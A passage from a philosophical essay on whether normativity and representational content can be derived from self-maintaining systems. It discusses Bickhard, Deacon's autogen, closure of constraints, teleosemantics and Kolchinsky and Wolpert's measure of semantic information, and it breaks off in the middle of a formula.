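For Bickhard, norms arise because some systems exist far from equilibrium. Unlike a stone, a flame or a bacterium soon ceases to exist unless certain processes continue. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) summarises Bickhard as deriving normativity from the difference between interactions that sustain such a system and interactions that undermine it. By that criterion, even a flame has a norm, because a draught that undermines it is bad for it.

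One possible reason to grant norms to bacteria but not to flames is that bacteria build their own receptors and motors. This is more promising than appealing to their ability to switch between ways of maintaining themselves. Some gas boilers also switch between ways of keeping a flame going, since they relight their burner when it blows out, but they do nothing to make or repair the igniter.

### Closure of constraints

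Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, define this difference as one between processes, in which things change or get used up, and constraints, which affect a process without changing during it. For example, a sloping board constrains a ball that rolls down it. C is a constraint on the process A → B at a time scale τ if C makes a difference to how A becomes B and the relevant features of C stay the same over τ. An enzyme meets both conditions during the fraction of a second in which it speeds up a reaction. Over days the enzyme breaks down, and at that scale it is a product of other processes.

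One constraint depends on a second if the second constrains a process that produces or repairs the first. A set of constraints is closed when every member depends on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. The rolling ball does nothing to maintain the board, so there is no closure. In a cell, enzymes help build the membrane, and the membrane helps maintain the conditions in which the cell makes enzymes.

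The cell is "closed" only in the sense that its relations of dependence form a loop. Energy and matter still flow through it all the time. Montévil and Mossio combine two earlier ideas. The first, from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, is that an organism produces every efficient cause within it, which is roughly whatever brings about a change rather than the material that undergoes it. The second, from Stuart Kauffman, is that work and constraints depend on each other, an idea Deacon also relies on.

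### How a heart acquires a function

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) use closure in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* to explain what it is for a part of an organism to have a function. When biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood, they imply that pumping helps to explain why hearts exist and that hearts are supposed to pump. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that is not something they are supposed to do in the same sense.

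Mossio and colleagues criticise other theories of biological function. One treats a function as any contribution to some capacity of a larger system, but this gives functions to the parts of a hurricane. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter require a disposition that improves the organism's chances of survival. Almost any effect would do that in some possible situation, so a heart would have an endless list of functions. Theories based on natural selection explain why hearts exist, but they base the norm for how a heart should work on what hearts did for the animal's ancestors, rather than on what the heart does for the animal now.

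On the organisational account, a part has the function of doing something if doing it helps maintain the organism's organisation and that organisation produces and maintains the part. Different parts must also make different contributions. During a single beat, the heart is a stable structure that directs the flow of blood. The blood supplies the heart's own muscle and the lungs, which control the gas exchange that oxygenates the blood. The heart still exists partly because it pumped earlier, and the animal needs it to keep pumping to stay alive. The heart's thumping sound maintains nothing, so making it is not a function. A flame has no functional parts because it has no distinct structures that maintain one another.

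Malfunction is harder to explain, because a heart that has stopped contributes nothing to the organism and so, by the definition, seems to have no function to fail at. Moreno and Mossio later addressed this by distinguishing the processes that make up an organism from the processes that regulate them, as Rider explains in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*. If a runner's nervous system signals for a faster heartbeat and the heart does not respond, the heart malfunctions by the standard that the regulation sets. This works for animals, but a self-maintaining system too simple to have any regulation would have functions and yet could not malfunction. That is a problem because a norm was supposed to be a standard by which things can also go badly.

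### Cycles that are not alive

Rain runs through rivers to the sea, where water evaporates and falls again as rain. This cycle sustains itself as long as the sun shines, but nobody supposes that droughts are bad for it. The definition of closure of constraints seems to exclude the cycle, because each stage turns into the next, whereas a constraint acts on a process without changing. The water also does not maintain the mountains that constrain it. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) accordingly lists the water cycle, along with candles and tornadoes, as a closure of processes that need not be a closure of constraints.

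A river bed comes closer to meeting the definition. It guides the water, and the water scours the bed and keeps it open. The river bed still doesn't qualify, because this loop contains only one constraint and the definition requires at least two. But it is hard to see why adding a second constraint of the same kind would create a norm.

García-Valdecasas raises a greater difficulty for autopoiesis, using an autocatalytic cycle like the autogen's but with three catalysts and no shell. The set of catalysts produces itself and, he suggests, may resist disturbance, but it does not work for anyone's benefit. Maturana and Varela said that such a set is not autopoietic, because its container fixes its shape. García-Valdecasas finds this exclusion somewhat arbitrary, since Varela defined life by how processes are organised, not by the materials involved.

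The same example, a beaker containing three catalysts, appears to satisfy the definition of closure of constraints. Each catalyst counts as a constraint because it survives the reaction it speeds up, and each is produced by a reaction that another catalyst constrains. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) states that all collectively autocatalytic systems achieve constraint closure. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, had judged closure outside biology "highly unlikely". Unless another condition is added to the definition, either the beaker has norms or closure is not enough for norms.

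García-Valdecasas concludes that nothing benefits from the cycle. On this view, the original molecules of A gain nothing because the cycle produces new ones, and the type A and the set as a whole are only abstractions. But the same argument would imply that nothing benefits from a bacterium's metabolism, since a bacterium also replaces its molecules. If anything does benefit from that metabolism, it is a continuing individual, and one needs a reason to count the bacterium as such an individual but not the contents of the beaker.

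García-Valdecasas finds that reason in Deacon's autogen, where the two processes limit each other and so create a higher-order constraint whose goal is to preserve the whole. To avoid circularity, he defines the system's target physically, as the configuration in which its dispositions to repair and regulate itself persist. This definition identifies an individual without mentioning benefit, but leaves open why reaching that configuration would benefit the individual.

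Rider defends closure against a related complaint by the philosopher Justin Garson, who thinks that organisational theories give functions to too many things. Garson's examples include a laboratory gas leak that persists because it knocks out anyone who comes to seal it, and a panic disorder in which each attack makes another more likely. Rider replies that such a disorder is part of a larger closed system and has a function only if it contributes to that system. Rider also repeats Mossio and Moreno's example of billiard balls on a frictionless table, which could keep one another moving forever but would not produce any billiard balls. The gas leak also lacks closure, since the escaping gas does not make the hole.

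But Rider relies more on the idea that closure is a theoretical model, which scientists should judge by its usefulness. Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto, for example, have used it to model breast cells growing in a fibrous gel. They treat the mechanical forces, the nutrients and the effects of neighbouring cells as interacting constraints, which experimenters can add or remove to see what each one does. On this view, odd cases that fit the definition are an ordinary drawback of its generality.

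This is a good defence of a research programme, but it does not answer the problem of the three catalysts, which Rider does not discuss. A model can help to explain how tumours form even if nothing is good or bad for the tissue itself. Rider also makes clear how much depends on the modeller's choices. For example, a modeller treats a red blood cell as a constraint when studying the reactions inside it, but as part of a process when studying the circulation. Anyone who claims that norms belong to the organism itself must show that they still hold when the description changes in this way.

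### Whether the account depends on history

Mossio and colleagues say their account grounds functions in an organism's current organisation. But a heart is present today partly because it was pumping yesterday, so the account also depends on the past, if only within the lifetime of one animal.

Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued in 2016 that the organisational account must look further into the past to explain traits that do nothing to maintain the organism that has them. Milk glands, for example, use a mother's energy and keep only her young alive. Defenders of the account had replied that parent and offspring belong to one longer-lasting organisation, which such traits help to maintain. Artiga and Martínez said that any plausible version of this reply explains a trait by what similar traits did in earlier generations, and so turns the account into a version of the historical theory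 it was meant to replace.

The argument is persuasive for milk glands but less so for hearts, because hearts do maintain the animal they belong to. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the derivation is circular, because the history of a lineage is as physical as the chemistry of a cell. But the theory would then lose one of its main attractions, the claim that the first self-maintaining systems could have had norms before any history of selection.

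### Why persisting should count as good

A bacterium's constraints are closed and well regulated. It will die without food, but it doesn't obviously follow that food is good for it. García-Valdecasas borrows from the philosopher Peter Hacker the distinction between being necessary for something and being there for the sake of it. A heart is necessary both for circulating the blood and for having a heart attack, but it isn't there for the sake of heart attacks.

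A defender of closure can correctly answer that circulation helps to maintain the heart and heart attacks do not. This shows that closure provides more than a list of necessary conditions, because it separates the effects that sustain a system from those that undermine it. But a chemist could draw the same distinction without calling anything good. Dry wood sustains a forest fire and rain undermines it, yet people don't regard the rain as a misfortune for the fire.

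The strongest reply appeals to the precariousness of living things. The parts of an organism decay once the whole stops working. Montévil and Mossio contrast this with a rock, whose parts do not dissolve when it breaks, and a computer, whose components do not disintegrate when someone takes it apart. Mossio and Bich express the organism's dependence on its own activity in the slogan "biological systems are what they do". An organism cannot first exist and then start maintaining itself, so the standard of persistence applies to it whether or not an observer takes an interest.

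This explains why the standard belongs to the organism, but not why meeting it is good. A theorist could close the gap by proposing that a simple organism's doing well is identical to the upkeep of its precarious organisation, as water is identical to H₂O. This would explain why poison is bad for a bacterium but a room's temperature is never bad for a thermostat.

It fits Pacific salmon less well. They stop eating and break down much of their own flesh on the way to their spawning grounds, and die soon after spawning. The journey fails badly if the standard is the salmon's own persistence. If the standard is the continuation of the lineage, the norm comes from reproduction, and Artiga and Martínez's argument applies again. Self-maintenance therefore supports a norm only in a thin sense, as a standard that comes from a system's own conditions of existence and that its activities can meet or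 miss. The claim that meeting this standard benefits the system still depends on the proposed identity.

### A threshold or a matter of degree

Deacon and the developmental biologist Michael Levin disagree about where norms begin. *Goals Go All the Way Down*, on the philosophy blog Footnotes2Plato, describes a public dialogue in which Deacon used the term "normative chemistry" for chemistry in which some outcomes are better or worse for a self-organising system. He insisted that the idea makes sense only if there is a beneficiary. Levin distrusts sharp lines between the living and the lifeless or between purposeful and purposeless things. He thinks that any system that can make an error is already subject to norms, and that purpose develops gradually from simpler adaptive behaviour. His evidence includes models of simple gene networks that can learn.

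Such models may show that learning is more widespread than most people assume. But an error is a departure from some standard, and researchers who train a simple system set that standard by deciding which response to reward. When a network gives the wrong response, it fails by the researchers' standard, but not necessarily by any standard of its own.

In a comment under the blog post, Levin wrote that "it's all about the observer" and that noticing agency in simple chemical reactions or sorting algorithms takes hard work. This could mean that observers often overlook agency that is really there, which fits the gradual view. It could also mean that observers make something an agent by treating it as one, in which case the norms no longer belong to the system.

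Deacon is right to ask who benefits, though he has not yet answered the question with the autogen. A threshold and a gradual increase may also differ less than the dialogue suggests. Montévil and Mossio allow a "tendency to closure" that comes in degrees. A chemical system could acquire norms gradually as it came to produce more of its own constraints. This would not imply that a gene network has norms when researchers supply all of its constraints.

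### Decay and deadlines

López-Díaz and Gershenson start from a diagram of a cell that makes its own parts, senses its surroundings and responds to them. They then remove relations from the diagram to find out what the simpler organisations can still do. They set no single threshold, and they use no single scale because some of these organisations retain different relations and cannot be ranked as more or less advanced. A loop like the autogen's is a candidate for minimal autonomy, which they define as the regeneration of a system's own constraints, but they add that this regeneration would have to be demonstrated. Without sensing and response, the loop would not be an agent in their sense.

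López-Díaz and Gershenson's main addition to the theory of norms concerns time. Every constraint in a living system works for a limited period, decays, and needs replacing before it fails. The cell that ran short of its repair protein had about three hours. Because of these deadlines, some courses of events preserve the system and others end in breakdown, and López-Díaz and Gershenson take this difference to ground a minimal norm. A diamond has no such deadlines, but the three catalysts in the beaker do if they break down or wash away, so timing alone does not show why a cell should have norms and the beaker should not.

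López-Díaz and Gershenson also hold that a system can revise its norms without ceasing to exist. For example, if a bacterium gains the ability to digest a new sugar, moving towards that sugar becomes a way of doing well. The underlying standard still seems to be staying viable, but what it requires has changed. They distinguish changes in the probabilities of events, in which parts of a system affect which others, and in the set of relevant variables. They lack a complete mathematical treatment only for the last kind, which corresponds to the most radical revision of norms.

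To test whether a system is closed, López-Díaz and Gershenson propose that investigators first declare its boundary, the period of interest and the variables that measure its viability, then disrupt a constraint and observe whether the system restores it. This test can refute a claim of closure, so closure is not just a matter of how someone describes the system. López-Díaz and Gershenson report no such experiment of their own, and offer their profiles of slime moulds and xenobots (small machines built from living cells) as hypotheses. Even if a system did restore the constraint, that would show only that it keeps itself within limits the investigators have named as viable, not that staying within them is good for the system.

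## How norms could give rise to content that can be wrong

A cell that maintains itself has, at least in a thin sense, a standard that its activities can meet or miss. Intentionality also requires some state of the cell to be correct when the surroundings are one way and mistaken when they are another. A theorist would have to explain why such a state is mistaken and not just unhelpful.

Bickhard, in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, points out that any account of representation must allow a representation to exist and be true, to exist and be false, or not to exist at all. A mere correlation, as with Dretske's fuel gauge, allows only two of these cases, because it either holds or fails. Bickhard tries to derive the missing case, a representation that exists but is false, from the way organisms act, while Deacon tries to derive it from the autogen.

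### Actions that depend on conditions

In Bickhard's theory, a process serves a function for a system if it helps to keep that system far from equilibrium. Functions are relative to the system, so a parasite's heart can serve a function for the parasite while harming the host. Whether a process helps also depends on conditions. Swimming straight on helps a bacterium if there is more sugar ahead, and otherwise wastes energy. Bickhard uses the term "dynamic presuppositions" for the conditions under which an action would help.

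Some of these conditions lie inside the organism. Circulating the blood, for example, helps an animal only if its kidneys are filtering it. But when an organism is about to act on its surroundings, the conditions for success lie largely outside it, and they may not hold. Bickhard concludes that the readiness to act attributes those conditions to the surroundings, and that the attribution can be false. The bacterium's swimming presupposes, roughly, that continuing to swim there will bring it food.

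Bickhard holds that a state gets its content from what the organism is then ready to do, not from what caused the state. When sugar binds to a receptor, the binding distinguishes surroundings that produce it from surroundings that don't, but carries no further information about them. He calls this contact. On this account, the state is about the conditions the organism's next action needs. Those conditions may be absent, so the state can exist and be false.

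A bacterium switches between swimming and tumbling, but many animals have several actions available at once, and one action can make others possible. A child who sees the front of a toy block can turn it over to see the back. These possibilities remain when the child puts the block away in a box, but not if someone burns it. Bickhard suggests that to represent an object is to have a stable web of such possible actions. Extending the idea to thoughts about dinosaurs or the fountain of youth would take much more work.

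Animals can sometimes discover their errors. If a child grasps at a picture of a block, the hand closes on nothing, and the child can try something else. Bickhard requires any theory of representation to explain how organisms can detect their own errors, because otherwise they could not learn from them. He also requires that content not depend on an interpreter. A dot in Morse code could stand for anything, so somebody has to know the code. By contrast, an arc of a circle could not be that arc without its relation to the circle's centre, and Bickhard thinks an action is related in the same way to the conditions for its success.

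In ordinary English, to presuppose something is to take it to be true, which is already a thought with content. Bickhard's definition avoids this by mentioning only the conditions under which an action would help. But it is not obvious that a presupposition in this sense can be false. A candle flame needs oxygen, but nobody would say that a flame in a sealed jar is mistaken about the air. Bickhard can answer that the bacterium, unlike the flame, switches between actions and may perform one that does not suit its surroundings, so its swimming has conditions of success. It is less clear whether these are also conditions of truth, since Burge's rabbit succeeds in staying alive by running at every rustle, although there is usually no fox.

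Bickhard also replies to the old objection that no norm follows from facts alone. The objection assumes that every new term in a derivation abbreviates older ones, so that a conclusion about norms could be translated back into plain facts. But the mathematician David Hilbert held that the axioms of geometry define "point" and "line" implicitly, by limiting what could count as a point or a line. Evert Beth proved that in ordinary first-order logic, anything that can be defined implicitly can also be defined explicitly, but Bickhard notes that implicit definition is more powerful in some other settings. This removes one argument that the derivation is impossible, though, as Bickhard acknowledges, it does not supply the derivation. Hilbert's axioms contain the word "point", and a theorist who defined "false" implicitly would likewise have to adopt and defend some principles that contain that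 word.

### From a self-repairing shell to a molecular record

In *How Molecules Became Signs* (2021), Deacon tries to explain how a molecule such as RNA could come to be "about" other molecules, without relying on an outside observer. He argues that being copied doesn't make a molecule about anything, though many biologists treat copying as enough to explain how DNA carries information. The engineer Claude Shannon's theory of communication concerns how accurately a message can be reproduced, and deliberately ignores what the message means. A change in a copied molecule is an error only to someone who wanted an exact copy. Deacon therefore looks for the simplest system that could interpret a molecule, and starts with the autogen.

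García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, argue that an autogen already represents its own end. They compare it to a driver who intends to reach the other side of town and has only a general idea of the destination, but one that limits which turns are worth taking. The autogen's counterpart to this idea is the mutual dependence of catalysis and shell formation, which they call the hologenic constraint. This constraint survives even when new molecules have replaced all the old ones. It exists before the shell is rebuilt, and it limits the chemistry to reactions that tend to restore it.

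They attribute three features of representation to this constraint. It is normative, because its target is the autogen's own persistence. It provides a memory, because it preserves a form of organisation through damage and repair. And it discriminates between two conditions, intact and disrupted, which they say creates a potential for error. But they use "representation" without implying a mind, as molecular biologists do when they say that a DNA sequence represents a protein. They also say that the basic autogen can represent anything outside it only as "non-self".

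García-Valdecasas and Deacon reply to the objection that this is a metaphor by arguing that the autogen literally re-presents its form, since the form recurs in new material. A wave also keeps its form as it passes through new water, but they would answer that a wave, like a growing crystal, does no work to counter disruption. That is a good reason to treat the autogen differently, but it relies again on the norm of self-maintenance and does not add truth or falsity. The comparison with the driver has a similar limit. An intention to cross town can go unfulfilled, but it is not false, whereas the belief that the bridge is open can be. Similarly, an autogen's end goes unfulfilled if its catalysts drift away before a new shell forms, but even if the constraint represents an end, it doesn't yet describe the world.

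Deacon's next design comes closer to doing so. To make repair more reliable, he adds binding sites for substrate molecules to the shell, and supposes that the shell weakens as more molecules bind. It then tends to break in surroundings where the catalysts can rebuild it. If shells differ in how many bound molecules it takes to break them, natural selection will favour those that break at about the right substrate concentration. Deacon concludes that the number of bound molecules indicates whether the surroundings are suitable, and that it does so for the autogen itself because the autogen's survival depends on it.

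The last stage concerns a molecule that stands for relations among other molecules. An autogen with more kinds of catalyst has more possible side reactions. Five kinds can form 10 pairs, and 20 kinds can form 190, most of which would waste material. Deacon supposes that early autogens made nucleotides, the building blocks of RNA, because these carry energy, and stored them safely by linking them into chains. The sequence of a chain affects its shape, and different catalysts stick to different shapes. Catalysts that stick next to each other react more often, so a chain that happens to have the right sequence promotes useful reactions and suppresses wasteful ones. If such chains are copied, selection can preserve the good sequences. The catalysts can then change, because the chain now brings the right ones together.

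Deacon acknowledges that this stage relies on chemistry that nobody has yet characterised, and it does not explain the genetic code. In a later reply to critics, *Minimal Properties of a Natural Semiotic System*, he claims only to have shown a biologically plausible way for signs to emerge, and says there may be others. The proposal does explain how one molecule could control many others because of its sequence, which is an important part of what biologists mean by genetic information. But a sequence that brings the wrong catalysts together is like a bad recipe, which produces poor results but isn't false.

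### A bacterium that swims towards a useless sweetener

The bacterium attracted by a molecule it cannot feed on is a test for both theories. Suppose that this sweetener binds to the receptors exactly as well as sugar does. The fraction of receptors occupied is then

θ = (s + m) / (K + s + m),

where s is the concentration of sugar, m is the concentration of the sweetener, and K is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied. If K is 10 units, half the receptors are occupied when there are 10 units of sugar, 10 units of sweetener, or 5 of each. The effect on the motors is the same in all three cases. A bacterium in a gradient of pure sweetener therefore swims towards it and starves.

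On Bickhard's theory, this bacterium has a false representation, because continuing to swim presupposes conditions in which swimming helps maintain the cell, and those conditions do not hold. The bacterium cannot detect the error through its receptors, because binding increases as it climbs the gradient, just as it would with sugar. A cell that also monitored its energy supply, and stopped climbing when the supply kept falling, would come much closer to discovering a mistake.

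Bickhard reaches a different conclusion about a similar case. A poison can mimic a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, by binding to the same receptor and causing the same response. Bickhard says this is at best a functional error, not a representational one. He could say that the bacterium differs because it acts on its surroundings, while the nerve cell only responds to a molecule. But the nerve cell's response also helps the animal only under certain conditions, which the poison violates. These conditions are outside the cell, though still inside the animal. If the difference between a functional and a representational error depends on whether one considers the boundary of the cell or that of the animal, it is less fundamental than the theory requires.

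Deacon's more sensitive autogen could fail in the same way as the bacterium. Sweetener molecules would bind to its shell and weaken it, so that it broke where the catalysts had nothing to work on. Deacon's account implies that the bound molecules wrongly indicated suitable surroundings. One could also say that a mechanism that usually opens the shell at a good time opened it at a bad one.

Both theories allow us to call the bacterium's state false, but neither gives much reason to do so. We can explain everything the bacterium does by what its receptors bind, how binding affects its motors, and the fact that this arrangement usually leads to food. Saying that the cell mistakes the sweetener for sugar adds no predictions, so "harmful response" is the better description here. Attributing a mistake would be more useful if the same inner state guided several activities, such as swimming and preparing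 to digest, and if failure in one led the cell to change the others.

### The frog and the black dot

A further problem is that whether a frog has made a mistake depends on which content its brain state has. A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in its normal surroundings are usually flies, but it will also snap at a pellet rolled past it. If the content is that there is a fly, or that there is food, the frog has made a mistake. If the content is only that something small and dark is moving, the frog is right about the pellet and unlucky that it isn't edible.

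The frog's behaviour in its pond doesn't settle whether it represents flies, food or small dark things, because the same snaps catch all three. The frog's evolutionary history doesn't obviously settle it either. Ancestors that snapped at flies left more descendants, and so did ancestors that snapped at food, because they were the same frogs making the same snaps. Jerry Fodor used this point against theories that base content on natural selection. The state of the bacterium's receptors is equally hard to interpret.

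Bickhard's theory gives an answer, though not a very precise one. The content is whatever conditions the action needs, and Bickhard says it is implicit, so the frog need not represent each condition separately. For a tongue flick to feed the frog, the target must be edible, within reach and not behind glass, and no gust of wind may carry it off. On this theory, a frog that snaps at a real fly behind a window is wrong in the same way as one that snaps at a pellet. People distinguish mistakes about what something is from mistakes about whether they can reach it. Bickhard could reply that frogs do not, and that animals come to separate such conditions only when they can respond to them separately. That is plausible, but it means the content derived for simple creatures is much coarser than that of a belief.

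### Explaining content by causes or by selection

Several well-known theories try to explain content in physical terms without mentioning entropy, energy flow or self-maintenance. According to the simplest, a state represents whatever causes it. If cows cause a certain state in someone's brain, the state represents cows. But a horse seen on a dark night may cause it too. On this theory, the state would then represent cows or horses on dark nights, and would be correct in both cases. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

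Fodor proposed that the mistaken cause depends on the correct one, but not the reverse. Horses on dark nights would not cause the state if cows did not, but cows would still cause it even if horses never did. Bickhard's counterexample is the poison that mimics a neurotransmitter. The poison affects the receptor only because the receptor responds to the neurotransmitter, and the neurotransmitter would still work if the poison did not, yet no false representation need be involved. Fodor's test is also hard to apply to the sweetener. Changing the receptor to exclude sugar would probably exclude the sweetener too, but the dependence might be mutual, since a change that excluded the sweetener might also exclude sugar. Fodor did not want the theory to cover single-celled organisms anyway, and argued in 1986 that they have no mental representations.

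Selection-based theories explain error by the difference between what a state is supposed to do and what it does. For Ruth Millikan, a state's content depends on the conditions that allowed earlier uses of it to succeed. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors when there was food in front of them, so the state means food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. Karen Neander looked instead at what the frog's visual system was selected to detect, and concluded that the state represents something small, dark and moving. In the sweetener case, Millikan's approach implies that the bacterium is mistaken, while Neander's suggests that its receptor has responded to just the kind of shape it was selected to detect.

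Fred Dretske considered bacteria that live in water without oxygen and contain tiny magnets, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so the magnets guide the bacteria away from the oxygen near the surface. A bar magnet held nearby can send them up towards the oxygen. Dretske saw that one could describe the bacterium's magnets as wrongly indicating the direction of safe water, or as correctly indicating that of the local magnetic field. He came to think that clear cases of misrepresentation require more, such as an animal that can learn to recognise the same thing by different signs. In his later work, a state gets the function of indicating something when learning gives it control over behaviour because it indicates that thing.

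Robert Cummins and colleagues objected in 2006 that selection can favour an organism for using content only if the content already exists, but on selection-based theories content exists only after selection. Defenders can answer that selection at first favours useful responses to a correlation that need not have content yet. This answer avoids the circularity, but it implies that content played no part in the success of the first organisms that had it.

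In 1987 Donald Davidson described a case that has become the standard objection to historical theories. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, standing nearby, while by coincidence the tree's molecules rearrange into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on theories like Millikan's and Dretske's he has no thoughts, at least at first. Davidson agreed that the copy would have no thoughts, but most people find this hard to accept.

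Bickhard makes a stronger objection using Millikan's own version of the case, in which a lion appears from nowhere and matches a lion in the zoo molecule for molecule. The two lions will behave identically, so if only one has a heart with a function, that function makes no difference to what happens. Selection-based theorists can deny that this matters. A banknote and a perfect forgery may be physically identical, but only the banknote is genuine, and its history explains how it came to be in circulation. Similarly, the zoo lion's evolutionary history explains why there are lions with hearts, even though it adds nothing to how the heart pumps blood.

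Swampman is less of a problem for theories based on self-maintenance. His heart keeps him alive as soon as it starts to beat, and on Bickhard's theory his readiness to act has conditions of success straight away. This considerable advantage has to be weighed against the problem of the sweetener, where, on the same theory, a bacterium has content that it seems not to need.

Selection on Earth acts on organisms that are far from equilibrium, but neither Millikan nor Neander holds that this is what gives a state its content. Someone who finds both Bickhard's and Deacon's derivations unconvincing could therefore still hold that a physical theory will explain intentionality without presupposing it.

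### Directedness without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject both the causal and selection-based strategies. They argued in 2013 that a correlation has no truth conditions. Smoke correlates with fire and tree rings correlate with age, but neither correlation represents anything as being the case. Correlation also holds in both directions, so one can infer a tree's rings from its age as well as its age from its rings, whereas a thought can be about a tree without the tree being about the thought. They think adding a function does not help. Selection can explain which things a frog's ancestors snapped at, but not whether the frog takes them to be flies or food, and unless the frog takes them to be something, it has no content that could be true or false.

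Hutto and Myin still regard the behaviour of frogs and bacteria as directed at things. With Glenda Satne, Hutto proposed that simple organisms have a basic intentionality without content, which they call Ur-intentionality. The whole organism is directed at certain things because its ancestors benefited from responding to them. Truth and falsity come later, with language and shared practices. On this view, the bacterium that aims at sugar and reaches sweetener instead is no more mistaken than an arrow that misses. This avoids having to choose a content for the frog, but it leaves the hardest step unexplained, which is how creatures without content could develop practices in which they say true and false things to one another.

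Abramova and Villalobos (2015), in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, think that even contentless directedness assumes too much. They find that nonliving things also have each property that is supposed to distinguish organisms. Water is selective, since it mixes with wine but not with oil. A metal bowl interacts selectively with damp air and remains a bowl while it rusts. Flames and stars not only stay intact but keep themselves going through their own activity, so if that is enough for Ur-intentionality, a candle flame has it too.

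Abramova and Villalobos take their explanation for why organisms seem to have goals from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A pendulum returns to the centre from any side, so a medieval observer might have said that it seeks the centre. An animal has many such stable conditions, which affect one another, and mechanisms that change its behaviour when one of them moves too far from its normal range. A thirsty animal keeps changing what it does until it drinks, and an observer says that it went to the kitchen to get water. Abramova and Villalobos compare this appearance of having goals to the sun's apparent movement around the Earth, which is natural and has a physical explanation, but which no one should use to explain the solar system.

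They also deny that an animal's senses and muscles are directed at the world. How the animal moves affects what reaches its eyes, which in turn partly determines how it moves. The environment is just one part of this loop. People call it the world because they observe the animal from there, and an observer in the gap between two nerve cells could call that gap the world for the same reason.

The comparison with the sun is less persuasive than it looks. Astronomers rejected the sun's daily journey because it conflicts with the Earth's rotation, but a goal does not obviously conflict with a mechanism for reaching it. We can explain in detail how water boils without concluding that it only appears to boil. The point about the loop also leaves out a difference between its parts. A bacterium builds and repairs its receptors and motors but not the pond. If closure of constraints belongs to the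 bacterium and not just to a description of it, this difference is a reason to draw the line at the membrane.

Abramova and Villalobos are more convincing when they ask what directedness adds. Once we have described how an organism's responses vary with its surroundings and keep it within its limits, calling it directed at sugar may only be a convenient summary of those facts. They propose instead that language, and with it content, develops when organisms repeatedly adjust to one another. They present this only as a sketch, so they too have yet to explain how the first true or false statement came about.

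### Weak and strong intentionality

Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, instead attributes representations to some single-celled organisms. At the weak end of the continuum, an organism's internal activity is about conditions that matter to organisms of its type, and always leads to action. The strong end consists of thoughts that need not lead to action, such as a belief about black widow spiders held by someone who lives far from any.

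A useful reaction counts as weak intentionality only if the organism gives up something now to stay within its limits later. For example, some wild yeasts feeding on glucose begin making what they need to digest another sugar, galactose, as glucose becomes scarcer but before it runs out. This takes energy they could have used to grow. Sims interprets their state as a prediction that glucose will soon be absent, together with an instruction to prepare for galactose. The yeast misrepresents its surroundings if it starts preparing because of a small dip in glucose when there is still plenty.

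This is a better candidate for content than the bacterium's swimming, because the yeast prepares for something that has not happened yet. But the yeast's state might only indicate that glucose has fallen, which would be true even in the case Sims counts as an error. And when the preparations turn out to be unnecessary, they may be a wasted precaution, like fire insurance on a house that never burns down, rather than a false prediction.

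Sims was replying to the philosopher Fred Adams, who argues that bacteria and plants process information but have no states with truth values. Adams gives the example of a person who feels a room getting warmer. The person's senses respond to the rising average energy of the air molecules, but the person need not think anything about molecules. Adams holds that cognition begins only with states that can separate the thought that the room is getting warmer from the thought that the molecules' average energy is rising, even though both describe the same event.

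Sims answers that cognitive scientists study many abilities that do not require concepts. For example, a baseball fielder can catch a high ball by running so that its position in the visual field stays steady, without calculating where it will land. This is a good reply to Adams's claim about what counts as cognition, but it does not show that bacteria or yeast have states that can be true or false, since the fielder's method may work because it does not represent the landing point. A continuum of behaviour from yeast to people is quite plausible, but it could begin with organisms whose states have no content.

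## Measuring meaning as information needed for survival

Bickhard and Deacon both base the content of a state on what helps a system persist, but neither gives a formula. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute have proposed one. They measure the correlation between a system and its surroundings, then calculate how much of that correlation the system could lose without harm to its survival. If the proposal works, one could compute from physics what a bacterium's receptors are about.

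### What a bit costs

In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that guards a door between two chambers of gas. The being, later known as Maxwell's demon, lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one chamber grows hot and the other cold. The demon seems to do this without any work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in 1929. Suppose the demon finds out which half of a box the molecule is in and slides in a partition to confine it there. The molecule can then do up to kT ln 2 of work as it pushes the partition to the far end of the box, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The demon needs one bit of information to gain this work, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

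In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. Charles Bennett later used this bound to resolve the puzzle of Maxwell's demon. The demon must clear its memory before it can repeat the process, and clearing it takes at least as much work as the demon gained. None of this requires a mind, and physicists have built small devices that do what the demon does.

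Landauer's bound on the heat released by erasing a bit is the same whether the bit records where the molecule was or the result of a coin toss. The bound connects information with heat, but it does not determine what any bit is about.

### Finding the bits that matter

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to go on existing. They start with mutual information, a standard measure of correlation. If p(x, y) is the probability that the system is in state x while the environment is in state y, the mutual information is

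I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))].

If food is equally likely to be in either of two places, the mutual information between its location and an animal's memory is 1 bit when the memory is always right and zero when the memory is unrelated to the location. Like any correlation, mutual information is symmetrical.

The asymmetry comes from viability, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert define as the negative entropy of the system after a chosen time τ:

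V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

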